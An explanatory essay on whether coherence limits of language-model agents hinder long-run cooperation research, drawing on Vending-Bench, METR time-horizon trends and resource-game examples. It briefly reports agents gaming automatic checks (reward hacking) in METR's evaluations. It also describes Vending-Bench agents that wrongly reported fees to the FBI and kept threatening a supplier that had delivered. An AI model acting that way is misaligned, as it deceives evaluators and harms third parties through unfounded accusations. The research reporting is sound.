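# Whether coherence limits of language-model agents are a transient obstacle for cooperation research

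## What coherence limits are and why they matter for cooperation research

A language-model agent is a computer program that lets a large language model take actions as well as produce text. In its simplest form, the program repeats a loop in which it gives the model the task and the recent history, the model selects an action, and the program carries out that action and adds the result to the history. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had such an agent run a simulated vending machine. In most of the experiments, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the history at each turn. The agent could retrieve anything older only if it had saved it to a scratchpad, a table or a searchable database.

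A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. The scaffold is the software around the model, which decides what goes into that window and supplies memory, tools, summaries and reminders. A simulated society is an environment in which several agents interact, trade, talk or make rules over many rounds. Researchers use such societies to study whether agents keep agreements, share resources and punish cheats. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a town hall where agents vote on proposals, and its scaffold gives every agent a log of events, a diary and a record of its relations with the others. A run is one continuous simulation from start to end.

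All of this depends on the agents keeping track of what is going on. Coherence is an agent's ability to keep its beliefs, commitments and actions consistent with its goal and with past events over a run. Saying that an agent believes a lake holds 100 tons of fish means only that its plans and messages treat the figure as true. The coherence limit is the run length beyond which an agent setup usually stops being coherent. It depends on the whole setup, including the scaffold, so one model can have different limits in different setups. A breakdown is a loss of coherence that ends useful behavior, such as a loop, a false belief the agent never corrects, or inaction. Every model that Backlund and Petersson tested in early 2025 broke down in some runs.

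Drift is a wider term that covers any gradual change in an agent's behavior during a run, whatever its cause. For example, agents that slowly come to trust one another are drifting. Disposition is an agent's tendency to cooperate or defect when it understands the situation. Cooperation researchers mostly want to learn about dispositions, but they observe behavior, which during a long run depends on both disposition and coherence.

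### Why cooperation takes many rounds

Shorter runs would avoid much of the trouble, but much of what researchers study about cooperation develops slowly. Reciprocity requires agents to meet at least twice and remember the first meeting. Reputation takes longer, because others must see an agent act often enough to form expectations about it. Researchers can see how strong a norm is only after someone has broken it. Shared resources can also run down slowly. One that shrinks by 2% a round is still two thirds of its original size after twenty rounds.

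Experiments with people show that stopping early can mislead. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet both earn more if both cooperate. During the first week, players defected earlier and earlier within each game. An earlier study, in which students played 20 to 30 such games, had found the same decline in cooperation and extrapolated it to zero. In the longer experiment, the decline stopped after about seven days. About 40% of the players kept cooperating for as long as their partners did, even though this lowered their own earnings, and their presence kept cooperation fairly high among the rest.

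Experiments of that length are rare. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites a meta-analysis of 237 basic public goods games, in which group members decide how much to pay into a common pot. Only three of the studies ran for more than 30 rounds.

Researchers have mostly kept games between language-model agents short, although the agents can play for as long as there is money for computing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, put the usual length at no more than ten rounds. They ran theirs for up to 500 and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Agents that saw no history hardly cooperated in the public goods and trust games, and showing them two past rounds raised cooperation sharply for most models. Longer histories then lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model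 and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds in view and 21% with 80. Liu and colleagues trace the decline to stray defections, which provoke retaliation that then stays in view for dozens of rounds. A ten-round game is too short to show this effect. The finding also means that agents with perfect recall would not automatically cooperate, which is one reason to want long runs with coherent agents.

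### A broken quota in round 400

Suppose ten agents share a lake under the rules of GovSim, a resource game that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each round's catch doubles, up to that limit. GovSim itself has five agents and twelve monthly rounds, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) still uses that size, so this example is much longer than current practice. In round 1, the ten agents agree to catch half the stock each round and split it equally. When the lake is full, each agent takes five tons, and the remaining 50 tons double to fill the lake again. The agreement holds for 399 rounds, but in round 400 one agent takes 15 tons.

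The agent may have defected, meaning that it knew the agreement and the size of the stock and took three times its share because that earned it more. In that case, its choice is evidence about its disposition, and the natural remedies are those that work on people, such as monitoring, punishment and better incentives. The finding may also hold for later models, since a longer memory does not by itself remove a willingness to cheat.

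The agent may instead have forgotten the agreement. It was made in round 1, and by round 400 it may lie far outside the context window. If a summary has also dropped it, the agent chooses its catch without knowing the quota. The catch then doesn't show whether the agent keeps promises, and repeating the quota in the scaffold every round would probably fix the problem. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) isolates this effect in an interactive puzzle game, which agents played for 200 to 400 actions with or without a store outside the model that held their commitments. Agents never abandoned their plan with the store, but did so on essentially every occasion without it. Binding error, a second kind of error that the paper tracks, stayed at zero in the runs without the store. The comparison covers one game and only two usable runs without the store, so the size of the effect may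 not carry over. Lost commitments are also common elsewhere. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive stories, finds that the best models kept fewer than 14% of the commitments they were supposed to keep, though some of those failures probably come from giving in to a pushy player rather than from forgetting.

The agent may also be wrong about the lake. Suppose it keeps its own tally of the stock, has forgotten the 100-ton ceiling, and now records 300 tons. Half of 300 tons, split ten ways, is 15 tons, so an agent that takes 15 tons is keeping its promise exactly. Including the correct stock figure in every prompt would help here, but repeating the quota would not.

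*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines a further possibility, that some promises fail from the moment an agent makes them because its deployment lacks an ability they depend on. A clear case would be an agent that has no memory between rounds but agrees in round 1 to a quota for round 400.

The other nine agents see only the 15-ton catch, and much depends on how they interpret it. The total catch is 60 tons, so 40 remain and grow to 80. If everyone goes back to catching half the stock, the lake stays at 80 tons, and a single round at three tons each would refill it. But if the agents have come to remember the rule as "five tons each", which gave the same catch for 399 rounds, they take 50 of the 80 tons, then 50 of the 60 that grow back, and in round 403 they catch the last 20. If they retaliate by catching 15 tons each, the lake is empty in round 401.

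Game theorists call this problem noise, meaning that an act may not match the choice behind it. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss adding generosity to a reciprocating strategy, so that a player lets some defections pass, or contrition, so that it accepts punishment for its own mistakes. In experiments with people, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, found that the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection. Rand and Fudenberg then let players see what their partners had intended, and cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise. Researchers studying a simulated society are better placed than most players to judge what an agent intended, because they can inspect its prompts, memory files and written reasoning, though the reasoning may rationalize a choice rather than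 explain it.

Researchers can also intervene. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents 20 rounds to complete tasks that required information from one another. Sharing was free, and the instructions told every agent to maximize the group's revenue. Groups of GPT-5-mini agents reached 39% of the best possible output and groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents 30%, which looks like much the same failure. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time:

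| What the software did | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 30% |
| Requested all missing information | 19% | 86% |
| Answered all requests | 95% | 26% |

GPT-5-mini did well once it no longer had to share. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but was poor at requesting information and submitting finished tasks. Small payments for sharing helped models that withheld information, and explicit step-by-step rules helped models that executed badly. The method does not distinguish deliberate withholding from forgetting, so an agent that fails to send something because it lost track of the request counts as uncooperative. This could matter a lot in a run much longer than 20 rounds. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of coding agents, instead lists failure to follow through on promises as a capability gap, although the same behavior in a simulated fishery would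 be taken for defection.

Whether overfishing is more likely to be deliberate or a lapse depends on how often each happens. Suppose a coherent agent chooses to overfish once in 1,000 rounds, and lapses of memory or belief also cause overfishing once in 1,000 rounds. The catch in round 400 is then equally likely to be either. If lapses become ten times rarer, the odds in favor of deliberate defection rise to ten to one. The rate of lapses therefore matters even to researchers who study only deliberate defection.

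### How long a group stays coherent

The simplest model of a coherent run has one parameter. Let p be the probability that an agent gets through a round without a fatal slip, an error that ends its coherence for the rest of the run. One agent then lasts T rounds with probability p^T, and N agents all last T rounds with probability p^(NT). Setting this equal to a desired chance of success q and solving for T gives the longest run one can plan for:

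T = ln q / (N ln p)

| Agents (N) | Per-round reliability (p) | Rounds at q = 0.5 | Rounds at q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 693 | 10 |

If each agent slips on average once in a thousand rounds (p = 0.999), ten agents have an even chance of all staying coherent for 69 rounds, and a 99% chance of all staying coherent for only about one round. In the fishery, ten agents and 400 rounds make 4,000 opportunities to slip. At the same slip rate, the chance that all ten are still coherent in round 400 is about 2%, and on average more than three of them are not. For an even chance that all ten stay coherent through round 400, the rate would have to be about one slip in 5,800 agent-rounds.

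Work on single agents already uses this formula with N = 1. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a continuous version to data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a steeper decline, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant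 failure rate predicts about three. A time horizon is not a coherence limit for a society, since METR's tasks, as Ord notes, involve no interaction with other agents.

The model assumes that slips are independent and that nobody repairs them. Independence between agents is doubtful when all ten run on the same language model, because a situation that confuses one may well confuse the others. Slipping together would make the group last longer. If all ten always slipped in the same round, the group would last 693 rounds, as long as a single agent, instead of 69.

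Independence over time is harder to judge, and the evidence conflicts. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data suggested that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. But Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that when some tasks are harder than others, the same curve can arise whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises, so curves of this kind cannot show which is happening. When Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths, they completed the shared first steps less accurately in the longer version, largely because the prompt contained longer lists.

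Other experiments also suggest that the failure rate rises during a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly small or older models. Success fell roughly geometrically with length in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but in long runs the accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents seldom recovered from an error. Sinha and colleagues found a cause of such a decline. Models made more mistakes when the history contained their own earlier mistakes. The effect did not shrink with model size, but it disappeared in models trained to reason before they answer. A constant p may therefore be a tolerable approximation for reasoning models on short prompts, but it is probably too optimistic in other cases.

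Repair would change the numbers more than any of this. If agents, or partners who remind them, caught nine slips in ten before they did damage, ten agents with p = 0.999 would again last 693 rounds. Contagion doesn't affect T, because the formula counts a run as over at the first fatal slip, but it can shorten runs in which the experimenter can tolerate losing some agents. Without repair, a run that remains usable after losing one of its ten agents has an even chance of lasting 177 rounds, but most of the rounds gained by tolerating that loss disappear if the first lost agent soon causes others to fail. The retaliation that Liu and colleagues observed could cause this, as could the emptied lake.

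### Three meanings of "transient"

Newer models stay coherent for longer, so p is rising. Whether the limits are transient depends on which models one has in mind.

Coherence limits could disappear for the best models, which is the sense of "transient" that matters to somebody who wants to know how the most advanced agents will treat one another. Even among the best models, the differences have been large. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps of a simple running sum a model could carry out in a single turn, and found 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

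Coherence limits could disappear for the models that researchers can afford, but this is likely to happen later than for frontier models, because the cost of a simulated society grows with the number of agents, rounds and repetitions. Liu and colleagues' design involves up to 378,000 rounds of play, and they used open models, none at the frontier. Three of the four models in Emergence World, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, come from their makers' cheaper lines.

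The limits could also disappear for the models in use. Companies do not replace every agent when a better model appears, and they give many tasks to small, cheap models. In September 2026, Mittal reported results for three proprietary models, including GPT-4o-mini, and described them as still widely deployed. GPT-4o-mini followed a hidden chain of four links every time, but followed one of sixteen links only 7% of the time. This result is relevant to what an agent may encounter when it deals with other people's software, though it does not show how well the best models of 2026 perform.

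In all three senses, the answer also depends on how researchers use the improvement. If slips become ten times rarer and experimenters respond by moving from ten agents to a hundred, the formula again gives 69 rounds.

Researchers can respond to these limits in three ways. They can design experiments around them, with runs short enough or scaffolds good enough that a broken agreement most likely reflects a choice. They can study the limits as risks of deployed systems, because real agents will forget and misjudge things and others will have to cope with those errors. Or they can wait for better models and spend their time and money on questions that don't need long runs.

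## How fast the length of reliable work is growing

The best evidence that coherence limits are receding is the growth of METR's time horizons. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and the leading models of November 2026 reportedly reach about a working week. An agent that completes a week of programming has presumably kept track of its plan and remembered what it had already tried. Whether the same progress would keep ten agents within a fishing quota for 400 rounds depends on what METR measures.

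### How METR measures a time horizon

METR updates its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as it tests new models. To measure how long tasks take people, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks from those fields as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

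An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software checks the results, and METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The curve has two parameters, and one can write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve stands at 80%.

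If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, a ratio typical of METR's first results, the formula puts its 99% horizon at about 12 minutes. This figure is extrapolated from an assumed curve, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. A METR researcher who helped create the metric estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Horizons at the reliability a simulated society needs may therefore grow about as fast, even though they are far shorter.

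The 50% figure also hides a good deal of variation between tasks. Among tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it never completed, which looks more like a missing skill than a chance slip during a long run. The horizon counts both kinds of failure, so it could rise because models have learned new skills, with little change in their coherence.

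### From seven months to less than four

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the recent trend came out faster:

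| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row keeps the original estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest. In the other rows, part of the difference comes from the tasks rather than the models. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which makes the estimated growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but it considers the new set better overall. These figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

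Progress in early 2026 was faster than an informed forecast had predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

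Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. This doubling time is about 110 days, which means a roughly tenfold increase per year. It lies between the 131 and 89 days in the table, and within METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure (107 to 161 days). So the fast growth of recent years has continued, with no clear sign that it is speeding up further. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) give the original chart's doubling time as about four months, which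 matches METR's trend since 2023 rather than its first published figure.

The pace may not last. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. In early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year* forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. The November figures do not yet show a slowdown. METR's data also cannot show where growth will level off, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential and METR has seen no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling.

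### How firm the numbers are

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added much longer ones.

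METR's human completion times are also least certain for long tasks. It had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

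The trend should be more reliable than the individual horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, all the horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that varies with the length of the task or the date of the model can change the trend. Growth from three and a half minutes to 40 hours takes a little over nine doublings. If METR's times were right for short tasks but double the true values for week-long ones, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be only about an eighth longer.

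If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error and has asked METR for the data. The METR researcher who wrote about the measure's limits reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, has a related worry. He thinks METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 because most of the long tasks lack measured times. The same researcher explains that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

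Cheating can also distort the results. An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide the scores. The correction matters most for the strongest models, because only a few very long tasks determine where their curves fall to 50%. Whether METR counts a handful of runs as successes or failures can therefore change the horizon a lot.

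Like coherence limits, METR's figures depend on the software around the model. When METR moved its original tasks to a different testing system, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. o3's scores fell by a statistically significant amount, but the change for Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. Neither change is large compared with a tenfold increase in a year.

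### Small gains per step

Under the formula that Sinha and colleagues use, small improvements in the models can be enough to produce a tenfold increase in the length of reliable work in a year. Raising accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing, from 69 to 138, and raising it to 0.9975 doubles the number again, to 277. Each doubling requires the error rate to halve, so the gain in accuracy shrinks from half a percentage point to a quarter of one. On a test of single steps, progress would therefore seem to be stalling.

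Sinha and colleagues studied long runs in a task without most of the usual difficulties. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the model received one word per turn, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), any failure had to be one of execution.

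All but the two smallest models carried out the first step almost perfectly. Yet when the best of them, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, answered without reasoning first, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, so a model that starts out nearly perfect must become less accurate in later turns. Within each family, larger models lasted for clearly more turns, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task requires.

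To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Larger models mostly overcame this problem, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) were nearly perfect at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call the second cause self-conditioning: a model's own earlier mistakes lead it to make more, whatever its size. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text continues, so the model may continue a pattern of mistakes.

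Reasoning models did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task rather than to produce a likely continuation. The model also does not see its reasoning from previous turns, so it may treat each turn more independently. Its written reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the prompt also helped the other models, but asking them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

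An agent in a simulated society can't make full use of this remedy because it needs to remember what it promised in round 1. Removing the earlier rounds from its prompt would remove the errors, but also the history that reciprocity depends on. Reasoning models may still resist self-conditioning when they must rely on their own record, but the running sum is a weak test of that.

The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so how they failed is now more informative than their scores. Sinha and colleagues found two causes of falling accuracy. Larger models remedied one and reasoning remedied the other, and both remedies were available at the time. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not add even four numbers when it had to answer at once, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add more than 100. These results support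 the view that coherence limits are transient, at least for models that use both remedies. However, Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world, where an agent has many more possible actions and more than one plan may be correct.

### Benchmarks and daily work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well their models do in their own employees' work, and the resulting horizons are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the same models is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models of September 2026, Naam gives an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal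 horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The longer figures in this comparison are estimates of the METR horizon, not METR measurements. Forecasters convert them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score from the research group Epoch AI. Any error in the conversion carries over into the ratios, and METR's own values were already unreliable at the top of the range. Still, a conversion error would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 33.

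METR itself had given reasons to expect a gap. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who knows the project would be faster. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to improve its tests. He and METR disagree less than the essay's title suggests, at least about current ability.

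Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continued for a year or two, it would be strong evidence that progress on benchmarks does not carry over to ordinary work. But four months is a short period, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would give only a little more than one doubling. Employees may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate and hide some of the improvement. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than most work.

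*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six current models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees when tested on tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The result counts against treating a work-week horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. It is weaker evidence about coherence, since an agent can remember everything relevant and still hand in work that a manager would reject.

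METR's November tasks suggest that judgment is one of the models' weaknesses. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The summary links such results to training with reinforcement learning, which works well when software can check an answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's move toward testing them on such tasks.

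### From software tasks to simulated societies

METR's measurements don't directly show how fast the rate of fatal slips in a simulated society will fall, because a round in a society differs from an hour of programming in several ways. If that rate did fall as fast as METR's horizon grows, ten agents with an even chance of all staying coherent for 69 rounds would, by the p^(NT) formula, have the same chance of lasting about 690 rounds a year later. A few more years at that pace would make coherence limits irrelevant to almost any experiment researchers now have in mind.

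The horizon is measured in human working time, whereas a coherence limit in a game is measured in rounds. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Hours of human work do not convert into rounds of a game at a fixed rate, so one cannot calculate a coherence limit from a horizon.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because somebody could split them among a thousand people. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to somebody who knows the earlier attempts. The 400-round fishery is a series of short tasks if the scaffold shows the agents the quota and the correct stock in every round and they need nothing else from the past. It is one long task if they must remember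 who overfished in round 30 and what the group agreed to do about it. METR's time horizon is informative about the second kind of society, which is also the more interesting kind for cooperation research.

Errors are easier to undo in software work than in a society of agents. An agent that breaks a program can run the tests, see the failure and repair it, and METR's score depends on whether the agent completes the task. An agent that overfishes by mistake may correct itself in the next round, but the other agents have seen the catch and may already have retaliated. Part of the growth in time horizons may come from better recovery, which helps less when others act on an error before the agent can undo it. But an agent that notices its mistake can also explain it, and getting better at that would help a society directly.

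Working with other agents also adds demands that METR's tasks do not contain. The METR researcher who wrote about the measure's limits notes that all of the tasks are self-contained and none involves repeated interaction with a person, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. The researcher says it therefore isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace somebody for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or could do the whole job alone. It is similarly unclear what a long horizon implies about an agent's ability to negotiate a quota with nine others. Such negotiation also resembles the work on which METR found models weakest, because no automatic check can determine whether a neighbor's large catch was a lapse or a betrayal, and the harm from misjudging it may appear only many rounds later.

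METR found that time horizons followed similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined, but at very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Longer tasks are also not always harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, did not predict whether a model would succeed, and the METR researcher does not know why. METR's comparisons suggest that coherence in simulated societies is probably also improving quickly, though from a much lower and so far unknown level. Measuring that level requires runs in which an agent's earlier decisions keep affecting it for many simulated months.

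## What newer models did in year-long business simulations

Business simulations resemble this kind of run. An agent that orders the wrong stock in March has less money to spend in April, and one that forgets an order may pay for the same goods twice. The Vending-Bench tests are especially useful because Andon Labs, the AI safety company that created them, has run them on one model after another since February 2025.

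### Misread deliveries in early 2025

In the original test, Backlund and Petersson gave an agent $500 and a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find wholesalers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent did the physical work on the first agent's instructions, and another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. It ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock.

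Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine models, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person who had never seen the task finished with $844 after five hours. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476. One person's result cannot show how reliably people do the job, though the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played.

Most failed runs went wrong in the same way. A supplier emailed an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. Its attempt to restock the machine then produced an error. Waiting or checking the storage again would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for bigger explanations. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept being charged, it reported the charges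 to the FBI as cybercrime. An o3-mini agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Few agents recovered. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up early but began selling again more than 800 messages later, after it noticed the date on an old email.

The case most relevant to cooperation involved Claude 3.5 Haiku. The agent checked its storage once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had taken its money without delivering. The goods then arrived, but the agent kept threatening the supplier with legal action, and its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. Although the supplier had delivered, someone who read only the emails might think that the agent was punishing a cheat or was simply hostile. In a simulated society, the target of those threats could have retaliated, and the dispute would have looked like a failure to cooperate.

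Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents failed because their context windows had filled up. On average, Sonnet's agents stopped selling 51 days after their 30,000-token window filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before theirs did. Across the nine models, the correlation between when the window filled and when sales stopped was only 0.167, though with so few data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75. But agents running on GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one, so a larger window probably would not have fixed the problem. The agents needed to stop treating guesses as facts and to check again when something went wrong.

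### Lasting the year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs each agent for one simulated year and scores it only on its final bank balance. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs based these complications on its experience with real vending machines, including the office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders than in the original test, so some of the improvement since then comes from the scaffold.

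Scores on the new version have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, averaged just under $5,500, according to Futurism. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in February 2026, and Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In early 2025, every model's tool use declined during a run. The best models seem to have largely stopped breaking down in the old ways on this task.

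The improvement extends to a cheaper model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, or 93% of Astra's score. A year of simulation with it cost $104 in fees, compared with $810 for Astra. At those prices, a year with ten agents would cost about $1,000 instead of $8,000. Researchers who cannot afford the leading model may therefore not have to wait long for one that stays coherent for a year, at least in a business like this.

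The balance is only an indirect measure of coherence, however. Andon Labs finds that the top models also buy at good prices, and an agent can remember everything and still negotiate badly. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a year-long simulation of online selling, therefore scores six abilities separately, including negotiation, fraud avoidance and learning over the year. Newer releases also do not always finish with higher balances. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 earned only $5,422. These results are not enough to conclude that the newer models forget more.

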